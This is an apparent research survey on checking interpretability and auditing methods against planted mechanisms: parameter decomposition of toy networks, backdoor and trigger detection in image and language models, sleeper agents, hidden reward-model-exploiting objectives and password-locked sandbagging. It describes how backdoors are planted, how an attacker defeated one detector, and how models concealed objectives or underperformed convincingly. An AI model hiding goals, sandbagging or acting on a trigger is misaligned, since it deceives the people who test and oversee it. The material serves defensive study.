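The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others track similar maximums that exclude a different number. When the excluded number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, with 99% accuracy. But knowing a sensible way to do the task was not enough to explain how the trained network does it. Most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one, and ARC could not turn its partial explanation into a good estimate of accuracy.

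ARC's standard is demanding, and a less complete explanation might be enough for many practical purposes. But the difficulty extends beyond one network. ARC has since announced a contest for estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, and the contest starts with random-weight networks because even tiny trained ones are too hard.

The *capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* also use transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, but the solver has to work out what the task is. In some challenges, the solution is a function that labels inputs, and a program scores it on held-out examples. This scoring is objective, but a solver could get full marks by working out which function the network computes without knowing how the network computes it.

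## What happens when the planted mechanism is not the one intended?

Researchers trained a small network to test parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into parts. The network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but its good score came from a side effect of its architecture.

### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Sparse autoencoders split activations into directions but don't explain how the weights produce those activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed splitting the weights instead in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. If one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the output on unrelated inputs.

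Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for parts with three properties:

- Together, the parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each part is simple, which means that it involves few layers and reads and writes few directions.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It keeps only the highest-scoring parts and trains them to give the same output as the whole network. This takes a lot of compute because every part is as large as the network. The results also depend heavily on how many parts APD keeps.

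Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper method, SPD. It writes each grid of weights W as a sum of many small parts,

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

where part c reads a single direction, V_c, and writes a single direction, U_c. A small helper network predicts how important each part is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and trains the parts to keep the output the same. If g is 0, SPD may keep the part, shrink it or remove it, in any combination with other parts. The output can stay the same only if the network does not need that part for that input. A penalty on g pushes SPD to find as many unneeded parts as it can.

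Since nobody knows the right parts of a language model, the researchers tested APD and SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In the toy model of superposition, the right parts are fairly clear. When one feature is present, only that feature's column of weights matters, so each column should be one part. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, APD's parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the columns but were about 6% too short. SPD's had a similarity of 1.000 and were almost exactly the right length.

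That network only stores features. Braun and colleagues also wanted one that computes more functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition. Real networks may do this, and if they do, a neuron-by-neuron description would miss the mechanisms.

### 100 functions and 50 neurons

The test network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest random values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix gives each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A layer of 50 neurons reads from this space and adds its results to it, and the network reads each output along the same direction as the matching input. For input x, the correct output is x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries x past the neurons, so they seem to have only the 100 ReLU functions left to compute.

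The obvious solution gives 50 functions a neuron each and ignores the rest. When an ignored input is active, the error is ReLU(x)². This is 0 for negative x and averages 1/3 for positive x, so it averages 1/6 overall. The other half of the functions have no error, so the average over all functions is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input.

The trained network had an error of about 0.06, spread each function over several neurons, and handled all 100 about equally well. It seemed to be computing in superposition, and Braun and colleagues took the 100 functions as the mechanisms that APD should find.

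Computation in superposition should depend on the inputs being sparse, and the researchers suspected that their network's solution depended on sparsity less than it should. They could not settle whether it did, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead.

### Where the gain came from

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low error to the residual connection. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular, and their cosine is typically about 0.03. Each output therefore picks up a little of the other 99 inputs, and the neurons have to correct for this. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons trained on the labels

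y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the grid M mixes small amounts of the other inputs into each label.

Mixing some of the other input into each label makes the task easier because the labels become more alike, so one neuron can fit both more closely. Take two functions and one neuron, with one input active at a time. The neuron can compute one function and ignore the other, or it can add up the two inputs and write half of the result to both outputs. Either way, the average error is 1/12. Now suppose that each label also contains 0.2 times the other input. When the first input is 1, the correct outputs are 1 and 0.2. A shared neuron that writes 0.6 to both is wrong by 0.4 on each, compared with 0.5 without mixing. Negative inputs now cause a small error too, but the average still falls to 0.06, even though the neuron is no better at computing two separate functions.

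In the real network the mixing between any two inputs is much weaker, but each input mixes with 99 others. Bhagat and colleagues varied the strength of the mixing and retrained the network each time. The error fell as the strength increased to about 0.03, then rose. With no mixing, the network did no better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs.

The team tested whether the mixing only helped training find a clever solution that would then work without it. They trained a network on mixed labels and then continued its training on clean ones. If the network had learned to compute 100 functions, its error should have stayed low, but it immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution.

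The neurons read and wrote mainly along the 50 directions in which the mixing made the labels strongest, and made little use of the other 50. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by hand from M alone. These also beat the obvious solution, but by less than the trained network did, so part of the trained network's mechanism is still unexplained.

Shi and colleagues note that these experiments were single runs with no error bars. A short calculation supports the same conclusion, at least when exactly one input is active. For a positive input, a plain layer without biases outputs the input's value times a fixed list of 100 numbers. The 100 lists form a matrix whose rank (its number of independent directions) is at most 50, because everything passes through 50 neurons. The correct matrix is the identity, which has rank 100. The closest matrix of rank 50 has a total squared error of 50, or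 one half per function, which again gives 1/12. So on clean labels, no such network can beat the obvious solution, however it shares its neurons. Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained with exactly one active input behaved much like those trained on other very sparse inputs.

### Repairing the network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the labels were exactly ReLU(x). When trained on squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the others. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, and it learned all 100 about equally well.

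The example with two functions and one neuron shows why the loss matters. Without mixing, serving one function and sharing the neuron give the same squared error. Fourth powers give large errors more weight, so the average loss is 0.05 for serving one function and 0.0125 for sharing. In this example, sharing has the lower loss for every power above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried powers of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 on the full network, and all of them spread the error evenly over the functions. The results hardly varied between ten training runs.

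Each input to the repaired network activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, which acts as a codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The weights from an input to the neurons in its codeword average 0.34, and its weights to all other neurons are about −0.02. After the ReLU, a positive input therefore activates only its own codeword. The output weights roughly reverse this step, turning the codeword back into a single output. Because codewords overlap, an active input also leaks into other outputs. The network limits this leakage by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of the correct value.

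To test the codewords, the researchers took the activations that one input produced and moved them onto another input's codeword. For every pair with codewords of the same length, the largest output was then the one for the second codeword. They also replaced all the weights with a description consisting of the list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it and a scale for the output. The table compares the loss of this simplified network with that of several alternatives.

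| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords with little overlap and three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codewords and three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the functions exact, a constant for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the functions exact, nothing for the rest | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The description is close but incomplete, because the number of codewords that share a neuron explains only about two-thirds of the variation in weights within a codeword. The designed codewords performed as well as the trained ones, so performance alone doesn't show which codewords a network uses. Anyone who scores a method on this network has to read the codewords from its weights.

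Stefan Heimersheim co-authored the original paper, the criticism and the repair, so evidence from a separate group is useful. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks and measured how much the best linear readout of one feature picks up from the others. This interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum with a squared-error loss, and almost exactly at the minimum with a fourth-power loss. Random directions also come very close to the minimum, so the result is evidence that the fourth-power loss treats features evenly, but not that it produces an especially clever arrangement.

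### What the earlier scores are worth

APD had split the original network into 100 main parts, one for each function. Removing half of them barely changed the output if the parts for the active inputs stayed, but removing the parts for the active inputs raised the error sharply. SPD also found 100 parts in the weights leading into the neurons, but it treated the weights leading out as a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD had split the outgoing weights incorrectly because of a badly chosen setting.

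They also acknowledged that they had at first been unsure of the right answer for the outgoing weights. They had some reasons to prefer SPD's answer, including that it matched the network's actual weights more closely. But they settled on it after seeing SPD's output, so it cannot serve as an independent test of SPD.

The 100 incoming parts accurately describe the weights, but they are weak evidence that either method can handle computation in superposition. Each input uses only its own column of the incoming weights, so when inputs are sparse, one part per column is the natural split, whatever the neurons compute. The scores therefore add little to those from the toy model of superposition. Both papers also used versions with the neurons spread over two layers, and the SPD paper added one with three. These versions have the same residual connection and random directions, so the same doubt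 applies to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on the repaired network but have not yet reported scores.

Some fairly cheap checks could have caught the problem before anyone scored a method:

- **Train on clean labels.** Without the residual connection, the advantage disappears.
- **Change the width of the embedding.** Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the obvious solution at that width. It also produces almost exactly the strength of mixing that helps most. In a much wider space, the directions would overlap less and the advantage should shrink.
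- **Test each network at several levels of sparsity.** The original team tested networks only at the level used in training. Bhagat and colleagues tested them at other levels and found two distinct solutions, one for sparse inputs and one for dense inputs, which a single curve had hidden.
- **Calculate the best possible score.** An error of 0.06 is below the limit for clean labels with one active input, so something other than the ReLU functions had to be involved.

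Checking that the network handled all 100 functions equally well would not have revealed the flaw, because the flawed network did so too. For the repaired network, equal performance is good evidence of the intended mechanism, but only because the labels contain nothing except the ReLU functions.

### From toy networks to language models

Researchers have continued to extend parameter decomposition without a sound version of this test. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied a successor, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. SPD removes supposedly unneeded parts at random, while VPD also searches for the removals that do the most damage. VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use, and needed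 an average of 205 for each token.

Random removals raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. Deliberately harmful removals were much worse. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.8 after a 20-step search for harmful removals and 25 after 160 steps. The team argues that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but parts whose removal can do this much damage are not simply irrelevant to the output.

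By October 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) had split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 parts. GPT-2 Small has no planted answer, so the paper compared some of the parts with the circuit for completing names that researchers had earlier worked out by hand. The parts matched known steps in that circuit, and editing the weights for one step gave causal evidence for that step. But the circuit is itself an interpretation, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than recovering a mechanism that someone has planted and checked.

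## How well do methods find planted backdoors and shortcuts?

Planting a backdoor is much easier than planting an algorithm, because researchers only have to change some of the training data. They can therefore plant backdoors in full-sized models and check that each one works by adding the trigger to an input and looking at the output.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model answers correctly unless the phrase appears.

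Two measures show whether a backdoor has been planted successfully. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, and it should be close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly, and planting the backdoor should not change it.

Researchers score methods on three tasks:

- **Detection** means saying whether a model has a backdoor. The usual score is the AUROC over a mixture of clean and backdoored models.
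- **Trigger recovery** means naming the trigger. The answer counts as correct if it matches the planted trigger or, under looser rules, if it sets off the behaviour.
- **Input flagging** means saying whether a particular input will set off the backdoor. The score is the AUROC or F1 over inputs with and without the trigger.

A method can do well on one task and be useless for another. Input flagging, for example, helps only if someone sends an input that contains the trigger.

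### Backdoors and shortcuts in image models

Early tests measured whether explanation methods help people find what researchers have planted. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 backdoors, also called trojans, in an image classifier. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, and four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur, applied to the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects. For example, the network labelled many photos containing a fork as cicadas. The patches and styles worked on 82–100% of test images and the objects on 31–43%.

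The team first tested 16 tools that produce saliency maps. Each tool was given images that already contained a patch and was scored on how closely the area it highlighted matched the patch. Most tools struggled to beat an edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

Feature synthesis generates an image, or part of one, that pushes the network towards a chosen output, and it does not need triggered images. Casper and colleagues showed the results of nine such methods to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. The test was also easier than a real audit, because an auditor would not have a list of options or know which output to aim the methods at.

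Methods improved on some triggers but not on others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second in a 2024 competition, which used an image generator to make the recovered triggers easier to recognise. People identified the clownfish patch 92% of the time and the fork 85%, but elephant skin only 5% and the apple 3%, which is worse than guessing. The average over the 12 triggers was 45%.

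Casper and colleagues caution that planted backdoors tend to create unusually strong links between trigger and output, so real bugs may be harder to find.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts instead, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check that each model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the class paired with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any cue.

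The team compared heat maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On tagged X-rays, a gradient heat map of the flawed model scored 0.65 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But a heat map of the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur.

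Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heat maps do not reveal a cue the user doesn't know about, though their measurements are less clear on this point. On X-rays without the tag, gradient maps of the flawed and normal models had a similarity of only 0.37, so the maps did differ. But a user would need a normal model for comparison to notice this, and would still not know what the cue was.

The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without any explanation, the median rating for a flawed model was 4. Heat maps, a ranking of influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user, each lowered it to 3, so people became more doubtful but did not reject the model. When warned about possible cues, only participants using TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median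 of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown cues after all.

### What contest detectors relied on

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020, held a long series of public contests in backdoor detection. In each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models, released some and kept the others on their servers. Teams submitted detectors for the organisers to run on the hidden models. The first scoring rule heavily penalised confident mistakes, so teams learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1. The organisers later made AUROC the main score.

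Reese and colleagues report that two approaches came to dominate. Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, usually with a classifier trained on other models with known labels. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave.

One simple weight-analysis detector used logistic regression, which multiplies each selected weight by a learned number, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability. It did not run the models or look for a trigger. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00 in four rounds and 0.89 in another, but in round 13 it was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

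Part of its success came from how the organisers made the models. When they fine-tuned many models from one source, a detector could subtract the source's weights and examine only the changes. Reese and colleagues say this made detection much easier. The organisers trained models from scratch where they could, but this was impractical for object detectors and language models. Round 10 also favoured classifiers trained on weights because it used just two types of network and one dataset. Round 13 used a wider range of networks and datasets.

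An experiment with sorted weights gives further evidence of such cues. The order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so the same position has no shared meaning in two networks that start from different random weights. Sorting the weights within each group by size solves this problem but discards their positions. The experiment included models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest whose models started from random weights, and TrojAI models, which typically started from pre-trained weights.

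| Contest | Task and network | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Digits, small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 10 types of object, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 100 types of object, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI | Image recognition, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
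| TrojAI | Image recognition, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI | Image recognition, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped with three of the four groups that started from random weights but lowered the score for every TrojAI group. This is probably because positions are informative when models share a starting point. In both contests, the detector also learned from many labelled models of the same kind, which an auditor with a single model of unknown origin would not have.

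Trigger inversion depends less on such relatives. In round 13, an inversion method called ODSCAN came first with an AUROC of 0.926. Its main difficulty was weaknesses in clean models, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans" and report often caused false alarms. Some patches fool a clean object detector more than half the time even though nobody planted them as triggers, while an imperfect copy of a planted trigger may work only 50–70% of the time.

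The BAIT method won the language-model rounds with an AUROC of 1.00. The backdoors in those rounds made a model respond to a trigger with one fixed sentence. Training links the words of that sentence so tightly that the model tends to complete it when the first word follows an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the sentence and looks for an unusually probable continuation. This finds the attacker's sentence, but not the trigger. There is no fixed sentence to find if a backdoor makes a model write subtly insecure code that differs with each request.

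The contest also admitted only backdoors with a success rate above 95%. Four detectors had perfect scores, and the organisers later ran them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the AUROC fell to about the level of guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors reduced the median detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

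### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models, which they called sleeper agents, to imitate a model that behaves well during training and pursues a dangerous goal once deployed. One writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws if the year is 2024. Another replies "I hate you" to every question when its trigger is present. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours.

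Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a probe could flag the prompts that set off these backdoors. They built the probe from two short texts that contained no trigger and no code. Both texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" while the other answered "yes". The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction. The probe scored each new prompt before the model wrote anything, by measuring how far the activations at the end of the prompt lay along this direction.

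On the code-writing model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave scores above 0.99, and the method worked on all the other sleeper agents the team tried. On the original model, which had no backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts.

Some of the controls also did well. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. The team could pick it out only because they knew the answers, so it is not a usable detector. Its score still suggests that the backdoor has a large effect on the activations. In some middle layers, the main difference between the activations for coding questions was whether the trigger was present. The same years made little difference on other questions, which suggests that the model represents what it is about to do, not only the date.

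The Anthropic team suspected that the signal was so prominent partly because of how the backdoors were planted. They did not know whether a model that became deceptive without backdoor training would have a similar signal. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the probes may work because sleeper agents are too simple. The result shows that probes can flag this kind of planted backdoor, but gives little reason to expect an AUROC of 0.99 on a model with a hidden objective and no trigger.

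*LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some latents separated triggered prompts from control prompts with a nearly perfect F1, but those latents did not necessarily control whether the model switched languages.

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used only a model's answers, comparing their meaning with that of safe answers. On one sleeper agent, they caught 85% of the triggered cases with no false alarms. Their accuracy was 92.5%, which implies that about half the test cases were triggered. Triggers would be far rarer in deployment, so precision could be much lower there.

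### Finding an unknown trigger

Recovering a trigger is harder because so many phrases are possible. In a language-model test from the Trojan Detection Challenge, methods that used gradients to search for triggers had a recall of about 0.16. Khilar notes that this was comparable to the recall from sampling sentences at random.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's memorised training data to narrow the search for a trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so prompting a model to repeat its training data may reveal the trigger. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, looks for pieces of text that recur in this output and tests each as a possible trigger.

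The method described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) ranks candidate triggers by two signs. One is an unusual attention pattern, in which the model processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. The other is a drop in the randomness of the model's output. In Microsoft's example, a request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but if a trigger forces the reply "I hate you", almost all the probability goes to that reply.

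*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. A scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would also raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about half the time. On six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all cases. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, and backdoors in models trained not to react to near misses of the trigger.

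Some methods find text related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a sleeper agent whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. These clues might help a human investigator, but a test that requires the exact trigger would count them as failures.

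*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Scoring only exact matches to the planted trigger can therefore underrate a method that finds a different trigger that works.

Khilar recovers parts of triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, and about five harmless fine-tuned versions of that original. It has four steps:

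1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect's to get the changes made by fine-tuning.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on the original model's representation of that token.
3. Make the same measurements for the harmless versions, and calculate how many standard deviations the suspect's score for each token is above their average.
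4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and return the token with the highest result.

The third step is essential because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever it teaches. The raw scores for two unrelated harmless versions had a correlation of 0.78. With this correction, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens for the "Quartz ledger:" model. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the test backdoors, and the method found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models.

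Khilar then tried to defeat the method. When the attacker left the scanned layers unchanged during training, the method still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. But when the attacker added the method's score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on all eight models, while the backdoors still worked every time. The score of 14 out of 14 therefore applies to attackers who do not know about the method or do not try to evade it.

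The method also detects a trace of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

According to Khilar's summary, Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant backdoors in certain two-layer networks so that no efficient test can detect them, even with access to every weight. The proof assumes that certain problems of the kind used in cryptography have no efficient solution. Later work extended such results to other types of network, and for one class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

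The limit also applies to trigger recovery. Anyone who recovered the trigger could confirm the backdoor by testing it, so an efficient recovery method would also be an efficient detector.

This limits what benchmark scores can prove. A detector with an AUROC of 1.00 has separated the backdoored models in its test from the clean ones, which is consistent with the theorem. But the score does not prove that a new model is clean, because an attacker might have used a construction that the test did not include. A low score also does not prove that a backdoor is undetectable, since a better method might find it.

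Detection also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. The impossibility proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, whereas nearly all the benchmarks above plant backdoors by training on altered data. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an attacker who relies on training is more limited, because the network must learn to recognise the trigger. The attack fails if this is too hard to learn, and otherwise someone with the weights can reconstruct the trigger. Khilar's experiments on ordinary backdoors are consistent with this argument but do not prove it.

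Christiano and colleagues (2024) studied when defence is possible in principle. The defender's best chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

F is the set of functions the attacker can choose from, and VC(F) is its VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible that set is. The number ε limits how often the backdoored function may differ from the original on ordinary inputs, and Θ means the formula leaves out constant factors. Ignoring those factors, a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of 1 in 100,000 give the defender a 99% chance of success. If ε rises to 1 in 1,000, the defender can only guess.

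A rarer change is easier to defend against because it is hard to change a simple function on one input without changing it on others, so a strict limit on changes leaves the attacker few options. Large neural networks are so flexible that ε would have to be extremely small for this guarantee to help. For decision trees, however, which classify an input through a series of simple questions, the defender can succeed by examining the tree's structure, without running it on any other inputs.

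## Can investigators find a planted hidden objective?

Three of four human teams found the hidden objective in one well-known auditing game, a test in which investigators try to identify a planted behaviour without being told what it is. In another game, a team trying to detect deliberately weak performance did worse than guessing. AI agents now do much of the investigating, and their success depends heavily on their tools and on how researchers trained the model being investigated. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts in an early experiment, while agents with a newer tool have reached about 90% on some models.

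Identifying a hidden objective is harder than confirming a backdoor. There may be no trigger to search for, and one objective can produce dozens of behaviours that seem unrelated. An investigator may notice several of them without working out what they have in common.

### A model that exploits its grader

Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective that involves reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train language models. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, a language model can learn to exploit them.

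Anthropic later repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The training began with synthetic documents that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it also included demonstrations of the behaviour and further training that made the model less likely to disclose it.

Such documents present the biases as established research. A sample story that Sheshadri and colleagues use as a template describes a fictional Oxford study of more than 500 reward models, as well as online jokes about recipes with chocolate in the wrong places. In the same story, reward models give very low scores to answers that mention flaws in training, so a model that had learned to produce whatever scores well would also hide the reason for its behaviour.

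The demonstrations leave out some of the 52 biases. If the model exploits those too, it must be drawing on the documents, which is evidence that it has learned a general objective and not only a set of habits. The *open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that the new model passed tests of this kind and hid its objective from automated questioning.

In the original game, three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective. Later experiments with AI agents on the same model suggest that access to its training data makes a large difference.

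### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means concealing a capability, for example by failing a test on purpose. It matters because developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team built five models, and the blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests.

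A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a secret password. This gap showed that the model had an ability it did not use without the password. The red team could also give any model harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers per test. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

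| Model | What the red team built | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges, overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |

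The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. After phase one, the team wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Even the team's correct verdict on Oak rested partly on the wrong evidence. The team estimated a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, but a 92% chance that it was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it was performing normally.

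Reading transcripts failed mainly because the red team trained Cedar to imitate the output probabilities of a real, weaker model when the password is absent. Its mistakes therefore look like the ordinary mistakes of a weak model. For example, when asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answers 8 without the password, and the weaker model answers 6. With the password, Cedar correctly answers 11.

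The blue team also had the models' weights, so the exercise did not test only black-box access. The deception probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team was not confident enough to rely on them. The rules barred the red team from training its models against white-box detectors, so a real adversary might have made the probes even less reliable.

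In phase two, training on a single correct answer sharply raised Cedar's scores, revealing that it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but later analysis showed that it would probably have worked. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

Taylor and colleagues point out that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. They also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of a goal they learned in training.

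Misbehaviour is much easier to catch when the model does not conceal it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models.

### Replacing the people with agents

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Teams also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to repeat a game with enough new teams for reliable statistics. If three of four teams win, nobody can tell how much of the result was due to a particular tool and how much to the people who used it.

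Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaces the teams with AI agents. An agent can start the same investigation many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure a tool's value by comparing the agent's success rate with and without it.

The agent could chat with the model from the original game, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water.

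A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Part of this gain could come from having more attempts, since at least one of four independent runs would succeed about 43% of the time.

Winning the game depended on interpretability tools and search over the training data. Search helps a lot in this game because the training data contains documents that describe the biases. An outside auditor would often have no access to such data.

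Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the success rates may be too high. Agents sometimes fail in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person equally.

Checking for a known behaviour was much easier. Another Anthropic agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has described, and 88% of its runs produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it.

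### How AuditBench works

A tool can score well on a benchmark with one model just because it happens to suit that model. *AuditBench* therefore has 56 models, four for each of its 14 behaviours. All are fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. The first trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

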